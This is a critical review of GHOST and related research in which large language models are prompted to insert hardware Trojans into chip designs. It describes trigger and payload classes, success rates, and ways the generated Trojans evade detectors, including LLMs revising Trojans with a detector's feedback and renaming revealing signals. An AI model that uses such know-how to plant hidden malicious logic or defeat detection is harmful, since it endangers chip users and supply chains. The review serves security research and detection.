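# GHOST and the use of large language models to insert hardware Trojans in chip designs

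## Hardware Trojans and the attack that GHOST assumes

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit that stays hidden until some condition activates it. GHOST (Generator for Hardware-Oriented Stealthy Trojans) is a research framework that automates the creation of these Trojans. It sends a general-purpose large language model the code of a clean chip design and a description of the desired Trojan, and the model returns an altered design. The researchers tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. GPT-4 did best, producing working Trojans in eight of nine attempts. HW2VEC, an open-source machine-learning detector, flagged none of the Trojans it finished analysing.

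Four academics wrote the paper: Md Omar Faruque and Abdel-Hameed Badawy of New Mexico State University, Peter Jamieson of Miami University in Ohio, and Ahmad Patooghy of North Carolina A&T State University. They first described the framework in *Unleashing GHOST* (2024), a preprint dated 3 December. A longer version, *Unleashing GHOST* (2025), appeared in the journal *Electronics* on 2 December. The two versions differ in important ways, including the attack scenario.

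### From code to chip

An engineer starts designing a digital chip by writing code in a language such as Verilog. The code specifies which values the circuit stores and how each one changes from one clock cycle to the next. This stage is called the register-transfer level, or RTL. The engineer may work for a company that sells IP cores, which are reusable circuit designs such as encryption units or memory controllers. Another company, the integrator, licenses several cores and combines them into one chip design.

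Synthesis software then translates the RTL code into logic gates and produces a netlist, which lists the gates and their connections. Further tools assign a position to every gate and wire, and the resulting layout goes to a foundry, the factory that makes the chips. Other firms may test and package them. The final customer usually sees none of these files.

According to *SENTAUR* (Bhandari, Sadhukhan and colleagues, 2024), companies split the work up to lower costs, gain access to specialist skills and shorten development times. But each handover gives somebody the chance to change the design. Shakya, He and colleagues (2017), in *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits*, name three parties that could be dishonest (the IP vendor, the company that develops the chip, and the foundry) and set out all seven combinations in which at least one of them is. What an attacker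 can do depends on the stage. A foundry has to work with finished geometry and look for empty space on the layout, whereas someone with the RTL code can edit a readable description of what the circuit does. Bhandari and colleagues think this flexibility makes the early stages easy to attack, and add that removing a Trojan becomes expensive later.

### Trigger and payload

A Trojan of the kind GHOST makes has two parts. The trigger decides when the Trojan activates, and the payload does the harm.

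A hardware Trojan in a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers could consist of a trigger and a payload. The trigger is a small comparator that outputs 1 for one particular pair of inputs and 0 for every other pair. The payload is one extra gate that flips the last bit of the sum when the comparator outputs 1. The adder still gives the right answer for every other pair. There are about 18 billion billion possible pairs, so a tester who tried a billion each second would need almost 600 years to try them all.

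The same thing happens in larger, real designs. Shakya and colleagues put a Trojan of 12 cells into a network controller of 102,047 cells, where a cell is a standard building block of one or a few gates. The Trojan made up about 0.01% of the circuit. When they simulated the controller with 5,218 random inputs, signals inside the Trojan switched 4,229 times, but the full trigger condition never occurred and the payload never acted.

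GHOST prompts its language models for three classes of payload. The first changes the circuit's function by corrupting a result, bypassing encryption or giving a user unauthorized privileges. The second leaks secret information, such as an encryption key, through an output, power consumption or small variations in timing, while the circuit keeps working normally. The third denies service by stopping the circuit, resetting it repeatedly or blocking access to something it needs. In the adder, the same comparator could trigger any of the three, depending on whether its output corrupts the sum, exposes one of the inputs or freezes the circuit.

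These classes come from Trust-Hub, a public collection of Trojans that hardware security researchers have used for over a decade. Trust-Hub has a fourth class, degraded performance, which GHOST leaves out. The omission is small, since Shakya and colleagues counted only three examples of that class.

### Why researchers build Trojans

Academics publish working hardware Trojans because data is scarce. Krieg (2023), in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, points out that nobody had by then reported a real hardware Trojan attack, so everything in the field rests on assumptions about what an attacker would do. Anyone who wants to test a detector, or train one by machine learning, can get examples only from other researchers. Krieg acknowledges that by publishing possible attacks, researchers also show attackers how to carry them out.

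For years each research team made its own Trojans to test its detectors. Shakya and colleagues, who built Trust-Hub's benchmarks, complained that these "home-grown" Trojans tended to suit the detector under test, which left no way to compare detectors. Their shared set had 91 benchmarks by 2017. Each is an ordinary circuit with a Trojan inserted by hand at a spot their analysis had marked as vulnerable. Documentation gives each Trojan's location and effect, and some benchmarks come with a golden reference, a copy of the design known to be Trojan-free. Between July 2020 and March 2023, Trust-Hub recorded users from 147 countries and 36 downloads a day, and the Trojan benchmarks were among its most popular items.

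How good are the benchmarks? Doubts go back some way. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Design* (2016) left some of them out of its analysis because they had no payload, or had a harmless one that synthesis tools would remove. Krieg went through the collection much more systematically. He took 83 of the 106 benchmarks then available and put four yes-or-no questions to each. Does the design do what its specification says, including the malicious part (correctness, C)? Does it cause harm that an attacker could deliberately set off (maliciousness, M)? Would it stay hidden during design and testing (stealthiness, S)? Does it survive synthesis (persistence, P)? A benchmark is effective, E, only if it passes all four:

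E = C ∧ M ∧ S ∧ P

Three of the 83 passed, or 3.6%. (The journal version of *Unleashing GHOST* gives the figure as 3 out of 86, which is a misquotation. Krieg's own paper has 83, and so do Bhandari and colleagues.)

One benchmark is supposed to leak an encryption key after a certain sequence of inputs, and it does so in a simulation of the RTL code. After synthesis, however, the trigger came on as soon as the circuit left its reset state, without any input sequence. In many of the benchmarks that come as netlists, the trigger is on wires that almost never change value. Krieg used a solver to search for inputs that would activate these triggers, and in almost every case he found none. A Trojan that nobody can activate poses little threat, and a detector's score on it is hard to interpret.

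Krieg's rule is strict, and some of the 80 benchmarks out of 83 that fail it might still be useful for training a detector. In Krieg's table of results, 30 benchmarks fail only on correctness. In several of these, which use a serial-port circuit, the Trojan works, stays hidden and survives synthesis, but the clean circuit around it cannot send data.

Trust-Hub's Trojans may also lack variety. In *ATTRITION* (2022), Gohil, Guo and colleagues object that Trust-Hub's makers had last updated the Trojans in 2017 and had placed them on randomly chosen quiet wires, whereas a real attacker would try to defeat current detectors. Researchers still use the collection. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026) tested two common machine-learning methods on 16 Trust-Hub netlists, and both scored worse when the test circuits belonged to a family missing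 from the training data. Detectors trained on Trust-Hub are therefore probably learning, in part, to recognize particular host circuits.

Tools for generating Trojans automatically existed well before GHOST. The first ones worked from templates and settings. TAINT (2017) required the user to choose the trigger, the payload and the location, while TRIT (2018) inserted Trojans into netlists by itself once someone had configured it. Later tools used machine learning. MIMIC (2022) extracted 16 features from existing Trojans, generated new candidates and ranked them against a model of what a Trojan looks like. *ATTRITION* and *Trojan Playground* (2023) both used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to find good places for triggers. Sarihi wrote *Trojan Playground* with Patooghy, Jamieson and Badawy, three of the four GHOST authors. Faruque and colleagues argue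 that all these tools have drawbacks that a language model removes: the template tools need a person to set them up, and the learning tools need training data, long training runs and often a fresh start for each new kind of design. They also complain that some of the tools are not open-source.

The argument is valid but limited. According to the preprint's comparison, TRIT and two other configurable tools were already automatic and needed no training time, so what GHOST adds is the ability to request a Trojan in plain English. GHOST also relies on models that OpenAI, Google and Meta had already trained at their own expense.

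GHOST was not the first attempt to insert Trojans with a language model, although the preprint's conclusion introduces it with the words "for the first time". Bhandari and colleagues at New York University described a framework for doing so with GPT-4 in July 2024, five months before the preprint. The journal version of *Unleashing GHOST* drops the phrase. It also acknowledges work by Kokolakis, Moschos and Keromytis, who used general-purpose language models to put Trojans into a processor, but faults their method for needing hand-written prompts each time. Neither version discusses the New York framework.

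### The dishonest integrator

GHOST assumes that the only attacker is the integrator, perhaps a company abroad, which is supposed to build a core into a larger chip. An honest designer, possibly an IP vendor, delivers the core as clean RTL code, and the integrator alters this code before building it in. The attacker changes nothing else. The synthesis tools work correctly, and the foundry makes exactly the chip that the files describe.

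Faruque and colleagues describe this threat model as similar to that of Shakya and colleagues, and it matches one of the seven combinations there, the one with a trusted vendor, an untrusted developer and a trusted foundry. But Shakya and colleagues had in mind a rogue employee or a compromised design tool. In GHOST, the tools are trustworthy and the integrator as a company may be the adversary. This is a larger assumption, because coworkers who might otherwise catch a rogue employee could now be taking part in the attack.

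GHOST assumes that the integrator already has the code and can change it, but that its engineers, working to a tight deadline, don't have time to understand the inside of a core that somebody else wrote. The language model reads the code for them, picks a place for the Trojan and writes it. The model therefore gives the attacker speed and skill rather than access, and how much that matters depends on how scarce speed and skill are. A patient attacker with good hardware engineers could have done the same thing by hand, as the makers of Trust-Hub did.

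Assumptions about the attacker also affect how the Trojans should be judged. Krieg counts an added input or output as a failure of stealth, because he assumes that the integrator is honest and would notice it or leave it unconnected. Four of the 14 working Trojans that GHOST produced have a trigger that depends on an added input, so they would fail his test. The objection is weaker in GHOST's scenario, because the attacker who adds the input is also the person who would otherwise have noticed it.

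The journal version of *Unleashing GHOST* argues, in a paragraph absent from the preprint, that the foundry and everyone after it receive only the altered design, with no unaltered version (a "golden reference") to compare it with. They therefore have to detect Trojans from the altered design alone. They cannot compare the two versions of the code line by line, search for suspicious signal names or compare lists of inputs and outputs, since all of these checks "inherently require access to both" versions.

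The line-by-line comparison does need a golden reference, but the other two checks don't seem to. Searching a file for suspicious names takes only that file, and an inspector with the core's data sheet could check its inputs and outputs without seeing the clean code, though a foundry might not have the data sheet or the RTL code. A golden reference also exists in this case, because the honest designer still has the original core. This affects which checks could expose a dishonest integrator.

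## Experiments on generating Trojans with language models

The attacker in GHOST's scenario needs a language model that can alter an unfamiliar design without breaking it. Faruque and colleagues tested three models released in 2023 and 2024 on this task. Of 27 attempts, 14 produced a Trojan that worked in simulation. Six of those 14 were poorly hidden because they would soon have activated by themselves in ordinary use.

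### How GHOST works

GHOST consists of prompt templates and Python scripts that work with a third-party language model. The prompt gives the model the role of a hardware security expert, describes the desired Trojan (its payload class, the general kind of trigger and the need for stealth), and instructs the model to review and explain its own work. The scripts run this prompt for every combination of design and payload class. They extract the altered code, an explanation and a Trust-Hub-style classification from each answer.

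In the pseudocode, the self-review is a separate step in which the model checks its first attempt and revises it if necessary. But in the preprint's template, the request for a review is part of the original prompt, and the answer starts with the finished code, so it is unclear whether the model ever revises anything. Either way, GHOST doesn't send compiler or simulator errors back to the model, so any mistake the model misses in its own review stays in the design.

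The journal version gives a generation time of one to two seconds per attempt, excluding all testing. That seems short for a model that has to write a whole file.

### The trial

The three host designs were a 52-line memory controller, a 430-line UART (a serial-port circuit), and a 768-line circuit for AES-128, a standard encryption method. Each model had one attempt at inserting each of the three payload classes into each design.

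Faruque and colleagues checked each altered design in four steps. They first compiled it, then simulated it with its original testbench to see whether it still worked normally while the Trojan was dormant. Next they wrote a new testbench by hand for each Trojan to try to activate it. Finally, they synthesized the design and repeated the simulation on the netlist, because synthesis tools delete logic that has no effect and may delete a badly written Trojan too.

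| Model | Attempts | Compiled | Still worked normally | Trojan activated | Survived synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 27 | 24 | 21 | 15 | 14 |

The published percentages are easy to misread, because each one is a share of the designs that passed the previous check. Llama 3's are 88.9%, 75%, 33.3% and 50%. To get its overall success rate we have to multiply them:

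8/9 × 6/8 × 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/9

Llama 3 got variable names wrong, left registers without a starting value and wrote triggers that no input could satisfy. GPT-4's only failure was a denial-of-service Trojan for the UART, which didn't compile.

These rates are rough because there were so few attempts. GPT-4 succeeded in 8 of 9, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 99.7% for its true success rate. Gemini succeeded in 5 of 9, which gives an interval of about 21% to 86%. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this wide would still appear about 30% of the time. GPT-4's lead over Llama 3, however, is too large to attribute to chance.

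The researchers rated the memory controller as easy and AES as hard, but the models succeeded five times out of nine on both, and four times out of nine on the UART. One possible reason is that the models probably didn't have to understand all 768 lines of AES. In the example the preprint describes in detail, GPT-4 changed only the top-level file, and the simulation combined it with two other files that hold the rest of the circuit. GPT-4 could also handle only 8,192 tokens (word fragments) at a time, including its own answer.

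The hand-written testbenches qualify the claim that GHOST is automatic. A script can insert a Trojan, but in this trial a person had to work out how to activate each one and confirm that it behaved as the model had described. Without this testing, an attacker would not know which half of the 27 designs to use.

### The 14 working Trojans

Ten of the 14 Trojans increased the number of cells in the circuit by less than 2%. The other four added 9%, 16%, 23% and 41%. These percentages depend heavily on the size of the host circuit. The AES circuit has 169,168 cells and the UART only 329, so the UART Trojan with the 23% overhead adds only 75 cells.

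The Trojan with the 41% overhead added 4,465 cells to the memory controller, which Faruque and colleagues attribute to the counter in its trigger. But one of GPT-4's AES Trojans has a larger counter and added only 375 cells in total, so most of the 4,465 must come from something else. Another AES Trojan left the cell count unchanged, because the synthesized circuit had 96 fewer two-input gates of one type and 96 more three-input gates. Three-input gates are usually larger, so the circuit's area may still have grown.

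For the journal version, the researchers also produced physical layouts of the memory controller and the UART, but not of AES, because the layout software ran out of memory. Three of the five memory controllers with Trojans came out very slightly smaller than the clean one, and all five could run 11% to 25% faster. The researchers suggest that the extra logic helped the software optimize the circuit. It seems at least as likely that the differences came from variation between runs of the software, which could be larger than the effect of a small Trojan.

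A Trojan also has to stay dormant until the attacker wants it. An appendix to the journal version estimates how likely each of the 14 is to activate in normal use, assuming random data and a clock that ticks 100 million times a second. The Trojans fall into four groups:

| What activates the Trojan | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A counter that fills up by itself | 3 | 0 | 0 |
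| Data or signals that are common in ordinary use | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An added input that someone has to switch on | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A very unlikely sequence of inputs | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The three Trojans with counters activate within about 10 milliseconds of the circuit starting up, and repeatedly after that. One of them wipes the state of the encryption circuit each time. A customer would have about a hundred chances to notice a fault in one second of use.

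For the next three, the appendix lists activation probabilities between 0.39% and 6.25% and labels them "low" or "medium", but these are the odds for a single event, such as one read from memory. A memory that handles 100 million random reads a second would meet a 1-in-128 condition about 780,000 times a second.

Only four of the 14 Trojans have a trigger that is both internal and rare, with odds of 10⁻¹⁹ or less. Gemini wrote three of them. GPT-4 produced the most working Trojans but only one of this kind, even though GHOST's prompts asked for a rare input sequence in two of the three payload classes.

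The others passed because none of the four checks measures how long a Trojan would stay hidden. The second check comes closest, but a testbench can't reveal a counter that fills up only after the testbench finishes. Krieg's test for Trust-Hub's benchmarks includes stealthiness as a separate requirement, which the six Trojans that activate in ordinary use would probably fail.

The journal version is inconsistent in a few places. For one UART Trojan, the counter limit in the text is about 15 times the one in the appendix, though the Trojan would activate within about 10 milliseconds with either. One appendix table lists two failures for GPT-4 and another lists one, which matches the main results. The text and the appendix also imply different address lengths for the memory, which would change the odds for one Trojan from 1 in 128 to 1 in 256. The main results table lacks the trigger columns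 that its description mentions, but the preprint includes them. These inconsistencies don't change the total of 14.

### Which parts of the prompt matter

The journal version adds an ablation study, which tests what each part of a system contributes by including or removing it. The study used only Llama 3, the memory controller and the denial-of-service payload, with ten samples for each version of the prompt.

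With a bare request, only five of the ten answers contained a denial-of-service Trojan, and the other five corrupted data instead. When the prompt included GHOST's description of the Trojan type, all ten answers were of the right type. Seven of them compiled, but only one still worked normally, and its Trojan never activated. With the expert role added, eight designs compiled, two worked normally, and one Trojan activated, but synthesis removed it. With the self-review added as well, eight designs compiled, seven worked normally, and two Trojans activated and survived synthesis.

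Faruque and colleagues conclude that all three parts are necessary. Their experiment can't show this, because they added the parts in a fixed order and never tried, for example, the description and the self-review without the role. The difference after adding the self-review was also small. If the self-review had no effect, two successes among the last 20 samples would both fall in the self-review group 24% of the time. There is better evidence that the self-review helps the model avoid breaking the host circuit, which it did in seven out of eight cases, up from two out of eight. The role made no clear difference to the results.

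The ablation also shows how much the main trial's results depended on chance. Llama 3's only success in that trial was on this same design and payload class, where the full prompt later worked in two of ten attempts. A rerun could easily have left Llama 3 with no successes.

### Trojans in a processor

GHOST's host designs are small compared with a processor. In *Harnessing the Power of General-Purpose LLMs in Hardware Trojan Design* (2024), Kokolakis, Moschos and Keromytis used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to put a Trojan into CVA6, an open-source processor that can run Linux. CVA6's code has 96 files and 28,559 lines, far more than these models could process at once. The researchers therefore asked the model which part of the processor performs the function they wanted to attack, then gave it only that part's file. The model summarized the file, found the relevant lines and changed them. The resulting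 payload disables a memory protection, letting an ordinary program overwrite the operating system's memory.

Kokolakis and colleagues then loaded the altered processor onto an FPGA, a chip that users can configure to behave like any digital circuit, and started Linux on it. A program without special privileges activated the Trojan and changed data in the core of the operating system. In a second attack, it crashed the whole system. The Trojan used 30 of the FPGA's basic logic elements, about 0.04% of the 72,606 used by the processor.

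This is stronger evidence of a harmful Trojan than anything in GHOST, whose Trojans ran only in simulation. But it shows less about what a model can do alone, because people chose the attack, divided it into steps and judged the answers. The attack took 12 prompts and 11 repetitions, and the GHOST team's complaint that this method lacks automation is fair. For four other kinds of attack, the researchers report only the model's suggestions, not tested Trojans.

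The SENTAUR framework of Bhandari and colleagues lies somewhere in between. They had GPT-4 write Trojans for a memory circuit, using five kinds of trigger and up to three effects for each, and compared each Trojan with a human-written version. The versions differed by less than 5% in the number of logic elements, although GPT-4's sometimes needed 17% more one-bit storage elements. They also had GPT-4 rewrite the trigger of the Trust-Hub benchmark that, as Krieg had found, activated as soon as the circuit left reset. After synthesis, the new trigger activated only after the right sequence of inputs. They also tested modified designs on an FPGA.

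Unlike these two earlier experiments, GHOST includes a count of failures. Bhandari and colleagues don't report how many of GPT-4's attempts failed, so their list of working Trojans is little evidence of how reliable the method is.

*NETLAM*, a later project, shows why the activation check is important. Sarkar, Arya and colleagues used GPT-4 and Gemini models to look for weak points in an AES circuit, write Trojans for them and compare the altered circuit with the clean one. They report five Trojans missing from Trust-Hub, and all five passed a formal equivalence check, which tries to prove that two circuits always give the same outputs. They treat this as a sign of stealth, but a Trojan that changes an output should fail a complete check of this kind, however rare its trigger is. One of the five is supposed to constantly alter a table of values inside the encryption circuit, so it should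 fail at once. Either that Trojan does nothing or something went wrong with the check. The researchers report no simulation in which any of the five activated, and the high severity scores they cite came from the language model.

### What models can do in 2026

The success rates above are for models that are now two or three years old. More recent evidence comes mostly from legitimate chip design, which requires many of the same skills.

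In *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 202 Verilog tasks in February and March 2026, with five attempts at each. They used the same open-source compiler and synthesis tool as GHOST. Gemini 3 Pro did best, solving 87.5% of the tasks (weighted by complexity) at least once. Failures at the synthesis stage had become rare, with only 195 of 32,320 attempts compiling and then failing to synthesize. Single attempts were less reliable. On a 100-point scale comparing each circuit with an expert's, Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.1 for its best attempts and 78.5 for an average one.

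Models had more trouble with circuits that have to follow a sequence of steps. *LLM-FSM* (2026) tested 18 models, including some from the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families, on designing state machines, which move between a fixed set of states according to their inputs. On average, 41.1% of first attempts were correct. That average includes a version of the task in a less familiar hardware language, on which the models did worst. All of these models are now out of date.

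Small tasks like these are also becoming less informative. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) cites the makers of a newer benchmark, CVDP, who consider the older ones increasingly saturated and too narrow. In 166 of CVDP's 783 problems, the model works as an agent, looking through the files of a small project, running tools and using the results.

Agents have since done much larger jobs. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that produced the finished layout of a complete processor from a 219-word specification in 12 hours, without human help. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) supervised agents that turned a very basic processor into one that can handle three instructions at once and reorder them to save time. On an FPGA, the improved processor did 12% more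 work per clock cycle than the better of two published open-source designs. The researchers recorded their interventions for three of the improvements, during which a human sent 11 messages to the coordinating agent.

The experiment closest to GHOST's task is in *From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026), because its agents had to change a large design that other people had written: BOOM, an advanced open-source processor developed over more than a decade. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol studied its performance, proposed changes, edited the RTL code and fixed their own bugs without human intervention. In less than a month they made the processor 2.34 times as fast on a standard set of programs. The new version ran all 30 trillion instructions of those programs correctly.

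In 2025 Faruque and colleagues still expected larger designs to be a problem, mainly because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. Cui and colleagues' agents deal with this by searching a database of earlier results and opening only the files they need. The agents also receive test results after every attempt, which GHOST's models never did. The researchers spent many months developing this system, so an attacker couldn't get the same performance from a single prompt. But an agent can now change a whole processor and keep it working, which Llama 3 often failed to do with 52 lines of code.

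## Experiments on detecting the generated Trojans

Faruque and colleagues ran their 14 working Trojans through one machine-learning detector, HW2VEC. It missed nine and never finished analysing the other five, although the preprint's abstract reports that all 14 evaded it. A retrained detector later found seven of the 14, and three language models each found at least 12.

### How HW2VEC works

*HW2VEC* (2021) introduced the open-source tool, which turns a circuit into a graph and the graph into a vector, a list of numbers that a classifier can take as input. *Technical Report for HW2VEC* (2021) describes two kinds of graph. A syntax tree represents the grammatical structure of the code, and a data-flow graph shows how values move through the circuit. HW2VEC can build either kind of graph from RTL code or a netlist. The GHOST researchers chose data-flow graphs and used HW2VEC's pretrained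 model.

In a data-flow graph, each node is a signal, a constant or an operation, and each connection shows that one value depends on another. A clean adder has nodes for its two inputs, the addition and the sum. A Trojan like the one described earlier adds nodes for the comparison, the values that trigger it and the gate that flips the last bit.

A graph neural network then processes the graph in rounds. Each node starts with a few numbers that encode its type. In each round, the network combines a node's numbers with those of its neighbours, so after two rounds they reflect every node within two steps. Finally, the network merges all the nodes' numbers into one vector and uses it to classify the circuit as clean or infected. The network needs no golden reference, but it can recognize only patterns like those in the circuits it was trained on.

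On Trust-Hub's human-made Trojans, HW2VEC had an F1 score of 0.926. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged designs that really are infected, with recall R, the share of infected designs that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Krieg found that very few Trust-Hub benchmarks are effective Trojans, so HW2VEC's score of 0.926 on them, out of a possible 1, is weak evidence of how it would do against a competent attacker.

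### Nine misses and five timeouts

HW2VEC classified all five infected memory controllers and all four infected UARTs as clean, taking between 7 and 11 minutes for each. The researchers stopped it after four hours on each of the five AES circuits, before it had finished. The preprint counts these timeouts as successful evasions. In the journal version, Faruque and colleagues call them inconclusive and limit the 100% evasion rate to Trojans that HW2VEC finished analysing.

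The timeouts probably have nothing to do with the Trojans. The journal version attributes HW2VEC's slowness to the researchers' hardware, a laptop with a mid-range graphics processor. But *TrojanWhisper* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024), a detection paper by the same four people, lists 21.1 milliseconds per design for GNN4TJ, a closely related detector from HW2VEC's makers. Seven minutes is about 20,000 times as long, which is too large a difference for the laptop to explain. The published time probably excludes building the graph, which can take hours for a circuit as large as AES. A clean AES circuit might well have timed out too, but the results table includes no clean circuits.

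HW2VEC missed all nine Trojans, but nine is also a small sample. If it could detect a third of such Trojans, it would miss nine in a row about 2.6% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 0% to about 34%. Even these figures assume that the nine tests are independent. The Trojans are in only two host circuits, so if HW2VEC can't handle one of the hosts, it will miss every Trojan in it.

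There is some reason to think this happened. Faruque and colleagues concede in the journal version that HW2VEC's training data contained AES circuits but no memory controllers or UARTs. All nine completed tests therefore used kinds of circuit that were missing from the training data, and testing on AES gave no result. They present this as a limitation of graph neural networks and "possibly the training data used", rather than a weakness in their evaluation, but it seems to be both. Putting a human-written Trojan into the same UART would have been a good way to settle the matter. If HW2VEC had missed that one too, we would have learned something about the detector but nothing about language models.

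The researchers say they used only one detector, HW2VEC, because few open-source detectors work on RTL code and published descriptions of the others leave out details needed to rebuild them. They reproduced HW2VEC's published accuracy on its own dataset, so they had probably installed it correctly. The shortage of usable detectors is a fair reason for a limited test, but it doesn't justify the word "undetectable", which appears in both versions of the paper.

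### A plain word search

The journal version adds a much simpler test. The researchers searched the code, ignoring comments, for words that suggest a Trojan, such as "backdoor" or "leak". They found at least one in 12 of the 14 designs, and 116 occurrences in all. After a language model replaced the revealing names with ordinary ones, the same search found nothing.

Faruque and colleagues say they deliberately left the obvious names in to make the experiment clearer. The second result is unsurprising, since the renaming targeted the words on the list. The first result still matters in practice, because the check that takes the least effort would usually have caught an attacker who used the models' output unedited.

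The test gives no false-alarm rate, but it includes one false alarm, on the word "payload". The clean UART uses this word for the data it carries, as communication circuits often do, so the researchers left it out of the UART searches. An inspector with an unfamiliar circuit would have to make many such exceptions, because "trigger" and "disable", which were also on the search list, are common in Trojan-free hardware code.

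### A retrained detector

In 2026 another research team tested the same 14 Trojans with a rebuilt version of GNN4TJ. They attribute GHOST's original result to designs that were missing from the detector's training data, rather than to the Trojans being especially stealthy. The old detector was trained on only 23 public designs. The team replaced its graph-building software and trained it on 884 clean circuits and 3,536 infected ones, which they made by running GHOST with the newer model GPT-4.1.

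The new software eliminated the timeouts, but a single model trained on all this data still missed all 14 Trojans. This fits poorly with the team's explanation, since the detector had been trained on thousands of Trojans from GHOST itself. It is also odd because four-fifths of the training circuits were infected, so even a crude detector might have learned to label most circuits infected.

The team then trained four models, one for each of Trust-Hub's payload classes, and flagged a circuit if any of the four did. This combination found seven of the 14: five of the six that deny service, but only one of the four that leak information and one of the four that change a circuit's function. The team singles out the function-changing class because the models could barely distinguish its graphs from clean ones. Without that class, the combination found six out of ten, the 60% reported in the paper's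 abstract.

How good is seven out of 14? The team gives no false-alarm rate, and all 14 circuits were infected. A detector that flagged half of all circuits at random would be expected to do equally well. Combining four models also makes false alarms more likely. If each wrongly flagged 10% of clean circuits, and their mistakes were independent, the combination would flag about 34%:

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

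The same team tested what happens when the attacker has access to the detector. Language models created new Trojans and revised them using the detector's feedback. In the first version of the experiment, 27 of 36 attempts produced at least one design that compiled. The detector caught 17 of these 27 before any revision, but only five by the end.

A later version added the model Claude Opus 4.5, a fourth host circuit (a processor), and tests of whether each design worked. Of 64 attempts, 23 produced a working Trojan that evaded the detector, including 11 of the 16 by Claude Opus 4.5. The team calls the other 64% the detection rate, but that figure includes designs that didn't compile or failed their tests, not only those the detector caught. Only about 37 of the 64 designs seem to have been valid, and the detector caught about 14 of them, so its detection rate against working Trojans was closer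 to 38%.

### Language models as detectors

GHOST's creators also reported the best results in detecting its Trojans. In *TrojanWhisper*, posted the same month as the GHOST preprint, they asked three general-purpose language models to find the 14 Trojans. The models received RTL code and a list of typical signs of a trigger or payload, which a language model had compiled from Trust-Hub. A model got credit for a Trojan if it correctly identified either the trigger or the payload.

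The clean circuits are public, so the researchers worried that the models might simply remember them. They repeated the test after another language model had rewritten each design without changing its function.

| Model | Found in original code | False detections | Found in rewritten code | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 of 14 | 0 | 12 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14 of 14 | 0 | 14 of 14 | 0 |
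| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 of 14 | 4 | 12 of 14 | 6 |

Checking a design took between 3 and 11 seconds on average, and GPT-4o cost less than one cent per design. The models don't seem to have relied on revealing names, since the three examples printed in the paper already have neutral names. These figures are from the preprint. *IEEE Access* published a journal version in 2026.

All 14 designs were infected, as Faruque and colleagues state. The false detections in the table are extra Trojans that a model reported in a circuit that already had one, so they don't measure how often it would report a Trojan in a clean circuit. A model that tends to report a Trojan in every file has an advantage in this test.

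The models weren't purely guessing, since in the original code 98% of the lines that GPT-4o identified as part of a trigger really were, against 82% for Gemini and 72% for Llama. For payloads, the figures were only 32% to 46%. The paper calls these scores "coverage", but its formula leaves out any lines that the model failed to mention.

A third set of scores in *TrojanWhisper*, for naming the class of payload, is hard to trust. The paper credits GPT-4o with ten correct answers out of 14. But its list of benchmarks gives six of the Trojans a different class from the one in GHOST's journal version, and three of those six classes also contradict the paper's own descriptions. If the researchers used this list to mark the answers, the scores are wrong.

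Despite these problems, *TrojanWhisper* is strong evidence against the claim that GHOST's Trojans are undetectable. The journal version of *Unleashing GHOST*, published a year later, doesn't mention it.

### False alarms

A larger experiment did include clean circuits. In *TrojanLoC*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with about 4,000 clean Verilog designs and had GPT-4.1 make four infected versions of each, one for each payload class. They deleted comments about the Trojans and replaced revealing names. About 20% of the designs in the resulting dataset are clean.

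Their detector, also called TrojanLoC, uses a language model specially trained on chip design code. It averages the numbers the model computes internally for each code fragment into one vector, rather than prompting the model for an answer. A second network compresses this vector to 128 numbers, which a classifier made of many small decision trees uses to detect Trojans. Xiao and colleagues argue that this method keeps information that is lost when code is converted into a graph. They also note that graph neural networks usually have few layers, so each node receives information only from nearby nodes.

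TrojanLoC scored an F1 of 0.98 to 0.99, depending on the language model and classifier. The paper doesn't list false-alarm rates, but they follow approximately from precision and recall, because there are four infected designs for every clean one:

false-alarm rate ≈ 4 × R × (1 − P) / P

| Detector | Infected designs flagged | Clean designs flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| GNN4TJ (data-flow graph) | 20% | 41% |
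| TrojanSAINT (netlist graph) | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 4% |
| TrojanLoC | 99–100% | 4–8% |

The estimates are rough because the published precision has only two decimal places. For GPT-4o, the true figure could be from 2% to 6%.

GNN4TJ did worse than chance, flagging clean designs about twice as often as infected ones. This is probably the best evidence on why HW2VEC missed GHOST's Trojans. A detector that misses Trojans only because they are stealthy should still classify clean circuits correctly. GNN4TJ did badly on both clean and infected designs, which suggests that it couldn't handle unfamiliar designs at all. It also couldn't process 14% of the designs.

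F1 can be misleading on this dataset. A program that labeled every design infected would score 0.89, slightly more than TrojanSAINT's 0.88. In a real supply chain, nearly all designs are presumably clean, so false alarms would matter much more. If one core in a thousand were infected, a detector with a 4% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 40 clean cores for each infected core it detected.

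TrojanLoC also may not do as well elsewhere. People presumably wrote most of the clean designs, while GPT-4.1 edited all the infected ones, so the classifier may have learned to recognize GPT-4.1's editing rather than malicious logic. Xiao and colleagues could have tested this by having GPT-4.1 make harmless changes to some of the clean designs. They also don't say whether they kept all five versions of each circuit together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, the classifier could have learned what the clean version of a test circuit looks like, which would be close to having a golden reference.

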